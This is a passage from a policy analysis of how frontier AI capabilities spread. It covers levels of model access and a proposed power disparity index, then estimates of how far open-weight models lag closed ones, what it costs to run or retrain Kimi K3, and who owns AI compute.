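| Running the weights at scale | Put many copies to work at once | The owner of any rented hardware |
| Training a successor | Produce a better model without waiting for anyone's release | Suppliers of chips and data centres |

At the first two levels, the developer normally decides who keeps access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators decide who gets which level of access, based on the user's purpose and on safety. This would stop a company from cutting off a critic at will. But a newspaper investigating the government might then depend for access on a regulator that government appointed.

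Being able to adapt a model through its developer's service may not give customers much more control. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI charged only $0.80 per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to train GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a customer's own data, but that a company offering this service can filter the data and may stop supporting older models. A legal-aid charity could spend months preparing examples from its cases, then lose its adapted model when the developer retires the original.

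Someone who holds the weights doesn't have this problem. Websites that host the files can delete them, which makes copies harder to find, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this doesn't affect copies people have already saved. A developer can still attach conditions through a licence, as Meta does with its Llama models, though these matter more to a company with lawyers and a reputation than to a criminal gang.

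Even an organisation that trains its own models depends on other companies for chips. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Neither is easy to replace, so a leading developer that lost access to either could keep its existing models but might struggle to train the next one.

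Having more control over a model on paper doesn't always let a recipient do more with it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it. Their ability to use it depends on resources such as hardware, on technical usability and on whether the model suits their purpose, for example by working in their language. A village newspaper that downloads a large model but has no machine to run it is worse off than one with a subscription to a hosted model. The judge should therefore record the highest level of access at which a recipient can do the job in question.

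Auditors need another kind of access, which doesn't fit the table well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out three levels of access for outside evaluators. "Black-box" evaluators get basic access and minimal information, which might be enough when a developer makes a small update. "Grey-box" evaluators get more of both, and "white-box" evaluators get the deepest access and comprehensive information. An auditor with white-box access may learn far more about a model than any customer, but she can't use it for her own purposes, and the developer may be able to end the arrangement. It is best to record the power to inspect a model separately from the power to use it.

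### A proposed index of power

Groups and levels of access describe what people have received, but not how much power anyone has over anyone else. In 2025 Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, proposed a way to track that. Their starting list has four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They treat power as something one actor has over another, and they break it down using the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl:

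- *Bases* are resources that A could use to influence B, such as money, data or computing hardware.
- *Means* are the ways A uses those resources, such as passing a law or filing a lawsuit.
- *Scope* is the range of B's behaviour that A can affect.
- *Degree* is how much A can change the chance that B takes a particular action.

Degree can be written as a difference between two probabilities. For an action *s*,

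degree = *P*(B does *s*, given A's influence) − *P*(B does *s* without it).

If a campaign raises the chance that a company publishes its safety tests from 20% to 50%, the degree of influence is 30 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also want to record what A gives up to exert influence and what B would lose by complying or refusing.

The index might cover, for example, civil society's bases, such as public attention and expertise in policy, and its means, such as audits and lawsuits. It might also cover how technology companies can influence universities by funding research, hiring their staff and controlling access to the best models. One possible indicator is the number of press releases an actor puts out. This is a rough measure of its means of shaping the political agenda, and it wouldn't fully show whether the actor changes what the media cover.

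The four groups are too coarse for judging diffusion. The technology sector includes both giant corporations and small start-ups, as the paper acknowledges, and a court would be in the same group as the ministry it is supposed to restrain. But finer groups take more work, because four groups have 12 one-way relationships between them and the eight used here have 56.

Kim and colleagues would have experts make the final choice of groups and indicators using the Delphi method. Participants answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own, repeating this until their answers change little. The organisers would recruit people from industry, universities, government and civil society, first through their own contacts and then by looking for whoever was missing. Anonymity is especially useful here because someone from a small charity might otherwise hesitate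 to contradict a company that funds it.

The paper designs the index but doesn't compute any scores. It bases its conclusion that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups on trends such as growing private investment in AI. It also doesn't treat zero as the ideal score, because governments, for example, should have more power than companies to make regulations.

### A newsroom and a defence ministry

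Suppose a defence ministry and a newsroom with four reporters use the same model to analyse documents. The newsroom pays for ordinary subscriptions, while the ministry has a special version on its own platform, much like the US Defense Department's GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

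The newsroom belongs with the checking institutions, even though it is the size of a small firm, because its influence comes from exposing what powerful people do. If a defence contractor owned it and decided what it could print, it would belong with the large firms.

The ministry belongs in the category of governments and militaries, and it counts as one recipient no matter how many people log in. The American rollout covers 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026). But the Pentagon decides what those workers may do with the models, and it can close their accounts.

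The judge lists document analysis as a capability for both the ministry and the newsroom, though the ministry has much more to analyse. Oliverio (2026) explained in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that the military version of ChatGPT is available for work with "controlled unclassified information", which is government material that isn't secret but that officials still have to protect. A newsroom would normally see such material only if somebody leaked it. If the ministry also connects the model to phone records or location data, the judge should add surveillance to the ministry's entry but not to the newsroom's, since the newsroom has no comparable capability.

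If neither holds the weights, both are in the top rows of the access table, where holders have the least control, and the supplier could cut either off. The newsroom could switch to another company's app the same afternoon, while the ministry might need months to move sensitive work. But the supplier would lose less than $1,000 a year by dropping the newsroom, at $20 a month per reporter. By dropping the ministry, it would lose a very large customer that has access to rival models on the same platform and the backing of a government.

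The effect on power depends on what the newsroom and the ministry can do to each other. In Dahl's terms, the model adds to the bases of both, but the newsroom's means are to publish what it finds, while the ministry's include tracing leaks and prosecuting the people responsible. If an official sends the reporters 40,000 pages about a failed weapons contract, the model lets them find the important pages in a day, where they might once have needed months. But if the ministry can use the same model to work out who sent the documents, the next official may decide not to send anything. The newsroom could then have less power over the ministry than before either had the model.

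## Measuring how long each group waits for a capability

The newsroom and the ministry in the last example had the same model at the same time. More often, recipients get a capability months or years apart, so anyone judging its spread needs to measure each recipient's lag separately. Most published figures compare only the best model the public can download with the best model the public can pay to use. The same method works for any group that gets a capability later, although these figures compare models rather than groups of people.

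### Turning scores into waiting times

The usual method looks backwards. It starts from the follower's best score, *s*, and finds *T*(*s*), the date when the frontier first reached that score. On any date *t*,

lag = *t* − *T*(*s*).

For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level by 18 November at the latest, so it was at least five months behind when it was released.

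The distance can also be measured in points. When Kimi K2.6 came out, the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of it. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which was 7.8 points ahead. This widened the gap in points by a quarter, but the lag had grown by only three days because the date when closed models passed 151.6 hadn't changed.

Epoch AI averaged both measures over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The best open-weight model trailed by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) and four months. These figures seem inconsistent, because the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months.

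Most of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Scores on the index are estimates, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its test results many times and recalculates the index each time. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

A rule like this keeps tiny score differences from counting as a lag. GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in April 2026, scored 149.94, against 150.00 for GPT-5, which was then eight months old. By raw scores, GLM-5.1 still hadn't caught up, though a difference of 0.06 points means nothing. But the rule also makes the measured lag shorter. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

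The division also assumes that the frontier rises at a steady speed, which it doesn't. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by about 11 points a year, and at that speed a rise of 8 points takes nine months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November. That is a rise of about 26 points a year since April, though scores published six months apart may not be perfectly comparable. At the faster speed, a rise of 8 points takes less than four months.

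If the frontier speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in capability, so measuring only the months would miss the change. A follower four months behind is about 5 points short when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and almost 9 points short when it rises by 26.

For judging power, the strict estimate of a six-month lag is safer than the headline estimate of four months. Under the 5% rule, an open model counts as having caught up unless the data clearly show that it is behind. Sparse data therefore shorten the measured lag, which makes diffusion look faster than it may be.

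### Why the estimates disagree

Other measurements from 2026 range from about two months to eight:

- CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks, covering cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It put the lag at about eight months.
- AISI reported a lag of four to seven months on cyber abilities in July, using 70 short tasks and some simulated networks.
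- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. This was in October.
- Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and measured each open model on the day its weights became public. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

The largest disagreements come from the choice of tests, especially whether developers can see them in advance. On the results that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. CAISI picked its tests before seeing any results and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

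On a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The wider gap on PortBench probably isn't due to a faulty set-up, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published result on the science questions.

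CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)),

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released one day earlier, scored 1260. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving some task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

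Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests, so it warns that its own estimate of a four-month lag may be too short. If so, the lag on real work could be longer than the lag on any index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a little evidence for this in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined coding and data analysis. But 11 tasks from one research group are too few to settle much.

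The lag also depends on the kind of ability. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), that model, released in June, was six months behind closed models on overall ability, matching one from December, but four months behind on cyber, matching one from February. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings.

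Epoch AI's figures seem to contradict CAISI's on whether cyber capability spreads faster than general ability, since Epoch AI reports a lag of four months for general ability and six to seven for cyber. Different rules for when a model has caught up may explain most of the discrepancy. The cyber figure, as Mantell and Stewart present it, compares scores directly. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Under the comparable, stricter rule, the lag for general ability is six months. Some of the cyber scores also rest on only a few tests.

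In cyber, the lag depends on the length of the task. In AISI's main simulated attack, a model must complete 32 steps on a network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a model from seven months earlier that wasn't at the frontier even then. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether such models lack the hacking skill for the next step or can't sustain long tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

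The choice of tests can change which model counts as having caught up. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, a gap that goes back to the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, scored models on four tests typical of their period, with the period's best result set to 100. By its measure, open models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

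The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by one day every day until a better open model appears, and then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. A figure taken on release day is therefore the lowest point of a cycle. Epoch AI's daily average avoids this problem and is closer to what a user experiences.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3.1 Pro lags behind the frontier vary widely by test. On Raschka's chosen index, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released about two months earlier. On a different index from the same company, it scored 55 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 53, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). If the worry is cyberattacks, the relevant lag is about five months, because AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about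 as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5 from June.

The general lag that Epoch AI measures has grown slightly since October 2025, when it averaged three months and 7 points, but AISI's measure of the cyber lag is now shorter than the six to ten months it found through most of 2025. Epoch AI's one-month increase is weak evidence of a trend, because switching between its two rules changes the lag by more than that.

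These methods can only time waits that have ended, so they can't measure how long people will wait for today's best model. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. No downloadable model had yet reached 368. If the next wait is much longer than earlier ones, a backward-looking lag will show this only gradually.

### The head start that public dates leave out

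All these figures start the clock when a closed model becomes public. Its developer had the model before that. If *h* is the time between a capability's first appearance inside the company and its public release, then

true lag = public lag + *h*.

Outsiders rarely know *h*, but they sometimes know part of it. OpenAI announced its model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scored 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored 148.2, followed on 27 January 2026, nine months after o3's release and thirteen months after its announcement. The extra four months are approximate, because the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. They also leave out however long OpenAI had o3 before announcing it.

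Some models never get a general release, or get one only much later. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected cyber defenders in April 2026 because it feared what attackers would do with it. When CAISI tested how well models could build working attacks from known flaws, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Measured against Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on cyber in June. But by then the organisations Anthropic had chosen had been using Mythos Preview, a far stronger model, for two months.

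A longer head start can also make the public lag look shorter. Suppose open models are six months behind and the leading developer starts holding each new model back for three months longer before releasing it. If open-weight developers carry on as before, the public lag falls to three months, because it is measured from the release date. The usual counter-indicator then looks more reassuring, even though insiders have gained three months of exclusive use.

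The bias is less clear between developers, because followers have unreleased models too. If Google had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 internally in August, it was closer to Anthropic than you would think from the release dates. This correction doesn't apply to the public, since a reporter can't use a model that is still inside Google.

### Why the last in line stay behind

A group can keep receiving new capabilities without getting any closer to the frontier. As training costs fall, more actors can reach each level of capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. At the same time, the largest spenders can reach higher levels than before, which is the performance effect.

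A small calculation shows how the two work together. Suppose a leader spends *B* dollars to reach some level, another organisation can spend *b*, and the cost of reaching any given level falls by a factor of *r* each year. The other organisation can train its own model to that level after

wait = log(*B*/*b*) / log(*r*) years.

The cost of training Pilz and colleagues' image classifier fell almost fourfold a year. If the cost of training language models fell as fast, a charity with $100,000 could train the equivalent of a $100 million model after a little more than five years.

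But the leader's money also buys almost four times as much each year. Even if it never raises its budget, it will still be five years ahead when the charity reaches today's level. If it doubles its budget every year, a model it trains two years from now will cost $400 million, and the charity will wait more than six years to match it. The wait for the newest level then gets longer, even though more organisations can reach each level over time.

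Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. They also report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, so organisations in most other countries start with very little.

In practice a charity can use a model that Moonshot or Z.ai has published instead of training its own, which cuts its wait from years to months. The short lags in the published estimates therefore depend on a few well-funded companies continuing to release their weights. If they stopped, organisations with small budgets would have to pay for access to closed models or wait until training became cheap enough.

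Whether being behind matters depends on the task. Any model above a certain level can read leaked documents, so only the access effect matters there. But when a ministry is hunting for the person who leaked them, the side with the better model has an advantage. The reporters protecting that person could get a stronger model every year and still lose if the ministry's model stays better.

### From models to people

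Few measurements of lag start from a group of people, but some of the dates above can be assigned to one.

Rival developers can catch up very quickly. Mantell and Stewart reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index when Google released it on 13 October 2026. Raschka's dates put Claude Fable 5.1's release at the start of September, so Google took about six weeks to match it. This was a strong result for Google, though, which hadn't been so close to the frontier since February.

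Google's partners had Gemini 4 Argon from 30 September, 13 days before the public. A subscriber to a closed model then waits no longer for a public release than a large bank does. This is the strongest evidence for broad diffusion in the figures, and it applies to most of what frontier models can do.

It applies less well to abilities that developers restrict. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without some of the safeguards that the public versions have. A small security firm could subscribe to GPT-5.5 on the first day and still be unable to use all of its hacking ability.

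For abilities like this, open weights may arrive first. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in stressing the dangers of Z.ai's weaker safeguards. GLM-5.3 crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview but scored 5 points lower on the cyber index, so the wait for an equally capable open-weight model was longer than five months.

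People who want to run a model on their own machine wait longest. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer gaming graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 allow a rough update. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scored 144.9 and has 35 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a high-end consumer card after compression. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.8 in December 2024, and o3 passed Qwen's level by April 2025, so the lag was between ten and fourteen months.

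This estimate is uncertain. The score is for the version Alibaba runs on its own servers, and its confidence interval, from 141 to 151, includes GPT-5's score. But if small models also do worse on private tests, the true wait is longer. In the same month, the best large open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, was six to seven months behind GPT-5 and hadn't quite reached its score. A household that needs privacy therefore waits several months longer than a company that can afford the hardware for a large model.

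Even rough dates like these are missing for courts, unions and ministries. A court clerk can subscribe to a new model on her own phone the day it comes out, but the court may take another year to approve it for case files, and the public release date doesn't measure that delay. A dash in the table marks a group with no figure of its own.

| Group | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
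| Leading developer's insiders | No wait; almost four months' head start with o3, from announcement to release | When each model first worked inside the company |
| Rival developers | About six weeks for Google to match Claude Fable 5.1 | More cases, and the rivals' unreleased models |
| Governments and militaries | — | Dates of early, classified or less restricted access |
| Large firms that buy AI | Public release day; 13 days earlier for Google's partners, as Mantell and Stewart report | Which firms get early access, and how often |
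| Small firms | Public release day for paid models; roughly two to eight months for open weights, from Raschka's lowest figure to CAISI's | When firms can put the models to work |
| Checking institutions | — | Time for approval, purchase and security review |
| Civil society | — | Any separate measurement; public routes are open to groups that can pay |
| Individuals | Public release day with a subscription; ten to fourteen months on their own graphics card, calculated from Epoch AI's scores | A newer direct measurement for home hardware, using private tests |

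## Working out who can run or adapt an open-weight model

The waiting times for open-weight models end on the day the weights become public. Anyone may then download them, but few people own a computer that can run the best ones. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out who can run Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026.

### How much memory Kimi K3 needs

K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them as 4-bit numbers in blocks of 32, and each block also has an 8-bit scaling factor, so one parameter takes up 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits. With eight bits to a byte, the whole model comes to

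2.8 trillion × 4.25 / 8 ≈ 1.5 trillion bytes,

or 1.5 terabytes. The released files are slightly bigger, at 1.56 terabytes, because they hold some parts of the model at 16 bits, as the chipmaker AMD (2026) explains in its instructions for running K3. Downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes about a day and a half.

Only about 104 billion of these parameters act on each token, which is a word or part of one, because K3 is a "mixture of experts". Nearly every layer contains 896 small networks, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two more that work on every token. Even a small user has to keep all the experts in memory, because the next token will probably need different ones. If the experts were chosen at random, a passage of 256 tokens, or fewer than 200 words, would use about 99% of those in a layer. The choice isn't random, but Moonshot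 designed K3 to spread the work evenly.

Fetching experts from a disk as they are needed would be very slow. By AMD's count, the 896 experts in all the layers take up 1,446 gigabytes, so each token needs about 26 gigabytes of them. A drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 2.6 seconds per token, or 43 minutes for a 1,000-token answer.

| Hardware | Total memory | Can it hold K3? |
|---|---|---|
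| One 32-gigabyte consumer graphics card | 32 GB | No, only about 2% of it |
| Eight 192-gigabyte data-centre chips | 1,536 GB | No, the files alone are 25 GB too big |
| Eight 288-gigabyte data-centre chips | 2,304 GB | Yes, with more than 600 GB to spare |

The model also needs the spare memory to hold the text it is working on. AMD estimates that a single text of a million tokens adds about 15 gigabytes per chip.

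A user on Moonshot AI's page for K3 reports that the model needs at least 16 Nvidia B200 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. The user also wonders about running it on a workstation with a terabyte of ordinary memory and two 32-gigabyte graphics cards. K3 would fit only if compressed to less than 3 bits per parameter, and the user hasn't tested how well it would then work. A keen hobbyist or a small firm might build such a machine, but most households wouldn't.

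### The price of a machine that can run it

The cheapest suitable machine Dugan (2026) could find in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* has eight 288-gigabyte AMD chips and rents for about $38 an hour. That is $27,800 a month, or about $334,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses it. Six chips would hold Kimi K3 for a single user, but the software splits each layer across two, four or eight chips, and hosts generally rent these chips singly or in eights.

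Dugan works for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out such machines and also sells K3 by the token. He advises single users against renting a whole machine, even though they would pay his employer far more for one, so his advice is fairly believable.

The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model by Raschka's measure, is no easier to run. Moonshot AI made it by training K3 further, and the official download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters. A household still can't run it on a graphics card, although TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes it as available for independent deployment.

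A newsroom that needs the model for one sensitive investigation might not have to pay for a month. If a host rented out the machine by the hour at Dugan's rate, five hours would cost about $190. The newsroom would also need someone who can set up K3, which requires a recent version of specialised software.

### Renting by the token

Most small users don't need their own machine. A host can run K3 for thousands of customers at once and charge each by the token. Moonshot and DigitalOcean both charge $3 per million tokens that the model reads and $15 per million that it writes. Suppose an official leaks 40,000 pages to a newsroom. At 500 words a page, that is about 27 million tokens, which K3 can read once for about $80. Kimi K3.1 Pro is cheaper, at $2 and $10, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

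So open weights can be useful to people and organisations without a data centre. The price of using a near-frontier model is no longer much of an obstacle for many of the jobs a newsroom, a union branch or a small builder might have.

People can afford very different amounts, though. At $15 per million output tokens, $20 a month buys 1.3 million tokens, or about a million words. A million dollars a month buys 67 billion tokens, 50,000 times as much.

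A million words is more than most people would read in a month, so $20 is plenty for someone who asks questions and reads the answers. It doesn't go far when AI systems work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a software developer, Peter Steinberger, whose bill of $1.3 million a month covered about 100 agents, or $13,000 per agent. If his agents worked around the clock, $20 would pay for a little over an hour of one agent's time each month. According to the article, he could cut the bill to $300,000, and $20 would then pay for about five hours.

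The ability to process large quantities of text matters most when someone wants to watch many people. At K3's price for reading, a ministry with a million dollars a month could have the model read 750 words a day from each of 11 million people. The ministry could therefore afford to read a whole city's messages, if it can get hold of them, while the newsroom could afford to read one ministry's leaked files.

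Large customers also don't have to pay the posted price. Dugan estimates that renting a whole machine becomes cheaper than paying by the token at about 1.8 billion output tokens a month. He estimates that a heavy user uses about 50 million tokens a month, or $750 worth, so it takes about 40 such users to justify a machine. A company could rent 36 machines for a million dollars a month. If each machine generated 2,000 tokens a second continuously, the company would pay about $5.30 per million tokens, roughly a third of the posted price.

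Small users could get the same discount by pooling their money. A hundred local newspapers could share one machine for $278 a month each. They would have to hire someone to maintain it and agree on who could see whose files, which might be harder than raising the money.

### What renting leaves in the host's hands

A company that runs K3 for its customers has much the same power over them as the developer of a closed model. It can set the price, close their accounts and read what they send. Dugan points out that many hosts don't store customers' data and have excellent privacy records. This may be enough for a builder pricing a roof, but a reporter protecting a source has more to lose if the host breaks its promise or a court orders it to start keeping records.

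A company hosting an open-weight model might save money by running a more heavily compressed copy, which could give worse answers without the customer knowing why. Moonshot has published a "Vendor Verifier" for checking how well other companies run its models.

But if a closed model's developer turns a customer away, she may not be able to buy the same model from anyone else. With an open-weight model, she can look for another host with the same files, perhaps in another country, and no host can charge much more than its competitors for long. Moonshot keeps some influence over the hosts through K3's licence, which sets commercial conditions for companies above certain revenue levels. These conditions affect a large cloud company much more than a charity.

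Renting a whole machine gives the customer more privacy, because she runs the software herself and no one else's service handles her requests, but the owner of the hardware can still switch the machine off.

### Falling prices and growing quantities

The amount $20 buys is growing fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year.

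One of the tests is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In early 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye (2026) find in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that this price fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

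*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, with the price of a fixed level of performance falling five- to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test but only threefold on another. The price of reading leaked documents may not fall at the same rate as the price of answering science questions. The newsroom's $80 job would cost about $27 next year if the price fell threefold, and about $6 if it fell thirteenfold.

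Closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna can also make AI cheaper. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leading developers less than they seem to, because those developers' own models are also becoming cheaper at any given level of performance. If he is right, many small users will get their cheapest AI from a company that can cut off their access.

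Falling prices also don't narrow the gap between large and small customers. If every price falls thirteenfold, the million-dollar customer can still buy 50,000 times as much as the $20 customer. The ministry's monitoring of 11 million people would cost about $77,000 a month instead of a million dollars, which a city police force might be able to afford.

Large users are also increasing their spending. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Before June, agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did, but by mid-August they did 3.1 standard workdays for every human workday.

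An outsider who wanted to work in the same way would have to pay these prices, though OpenAI's own costs are probably lower. Over 20 working days, the median researcher's use comes to at least $12,000, or 600 times what the $20 customer spends in a month.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month. That can't last long, since after a year the median researcher would be spending about $2.5 million a day. Willison (2026) noticed that the spending rose most steeply from late July and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, early access gave insiders a better model and also led them to use AI far more.

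### Who owns the chips

In the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart reported an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon be running at once, an upper bound that assumed cheap models. That would be about one agent for every four people on Earth if they were shared equally. But whoever controls the chips decides what the agents work on or who can rent them.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Meta's share at about 10%, which leaves roughly 61% for the other four. Stead and Hobbs's figure of over two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone therefore looks too high.

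Chinese companies owned just over 5% of AI hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, this is a strikingly small share for the companies behind most of the best open-weight models.

Owning chips and using them are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025, counted in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

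- OpenAI: 1.7 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.6 million
- Anthropic: 1.2 million
- Meta's AI laboratory: 1 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.6 million

Some of these numbers have wide ranges, such as Google DeepMind's, which is 1 million to 2.5 million. Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to uses such as recommending social media posts, running smaller developers' models and serving open-weight models to paying customers.

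By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. That is about one for every 400 people in the world.

OpenAI rents its chips too, so renting doesn't necessarily mean an organization is weak. A host would lose billions of dollars by dropping OpenAI but very little by dropping a newspaper. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The difference between large and small customers matters most when chips are scarce. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% during the year, and Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. Better models can make a given task cheaper even as chips become more expensive, but a charity that rents a whole machine pays the higher price directly.

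The largest customers' share may also grow. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use each year while the total triples, so their share doubles in two and a half years. Epoch AI extrapolated this from two years of rapid growth, and doubts that the world can keep building data centres fast enough for that growth to continue.

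### Who can retrain or distil a model

Someone who runs K3 as released gets the model Moonshot chose to make, including its refusals and other tendencies. Retraining it takes far more hardware than running it, partly because 4-bit numbers are too coarse for training. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each parameter to hold the weights and a record of how they are changing. K3 would need 45 terabytes of memory, or 20 of Dugan's eight-chip machines, which would cost about $556,000 a month, excluding salaries.

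Cheaper methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, but the machine still has to hold the whole model in memory. A law firm might be able to adapt a model this way for a particular kind of contract. Moonshot AI's own retraining was much larger. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes letting the model learn by trial and error across hundreds of fields at once, using much more compute than the equivalent stage of training for K3.

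Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, looks like a way to avoid the cost. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far this and other shortcuts can help companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, which is about what many open-weight developers have. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of them, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined.

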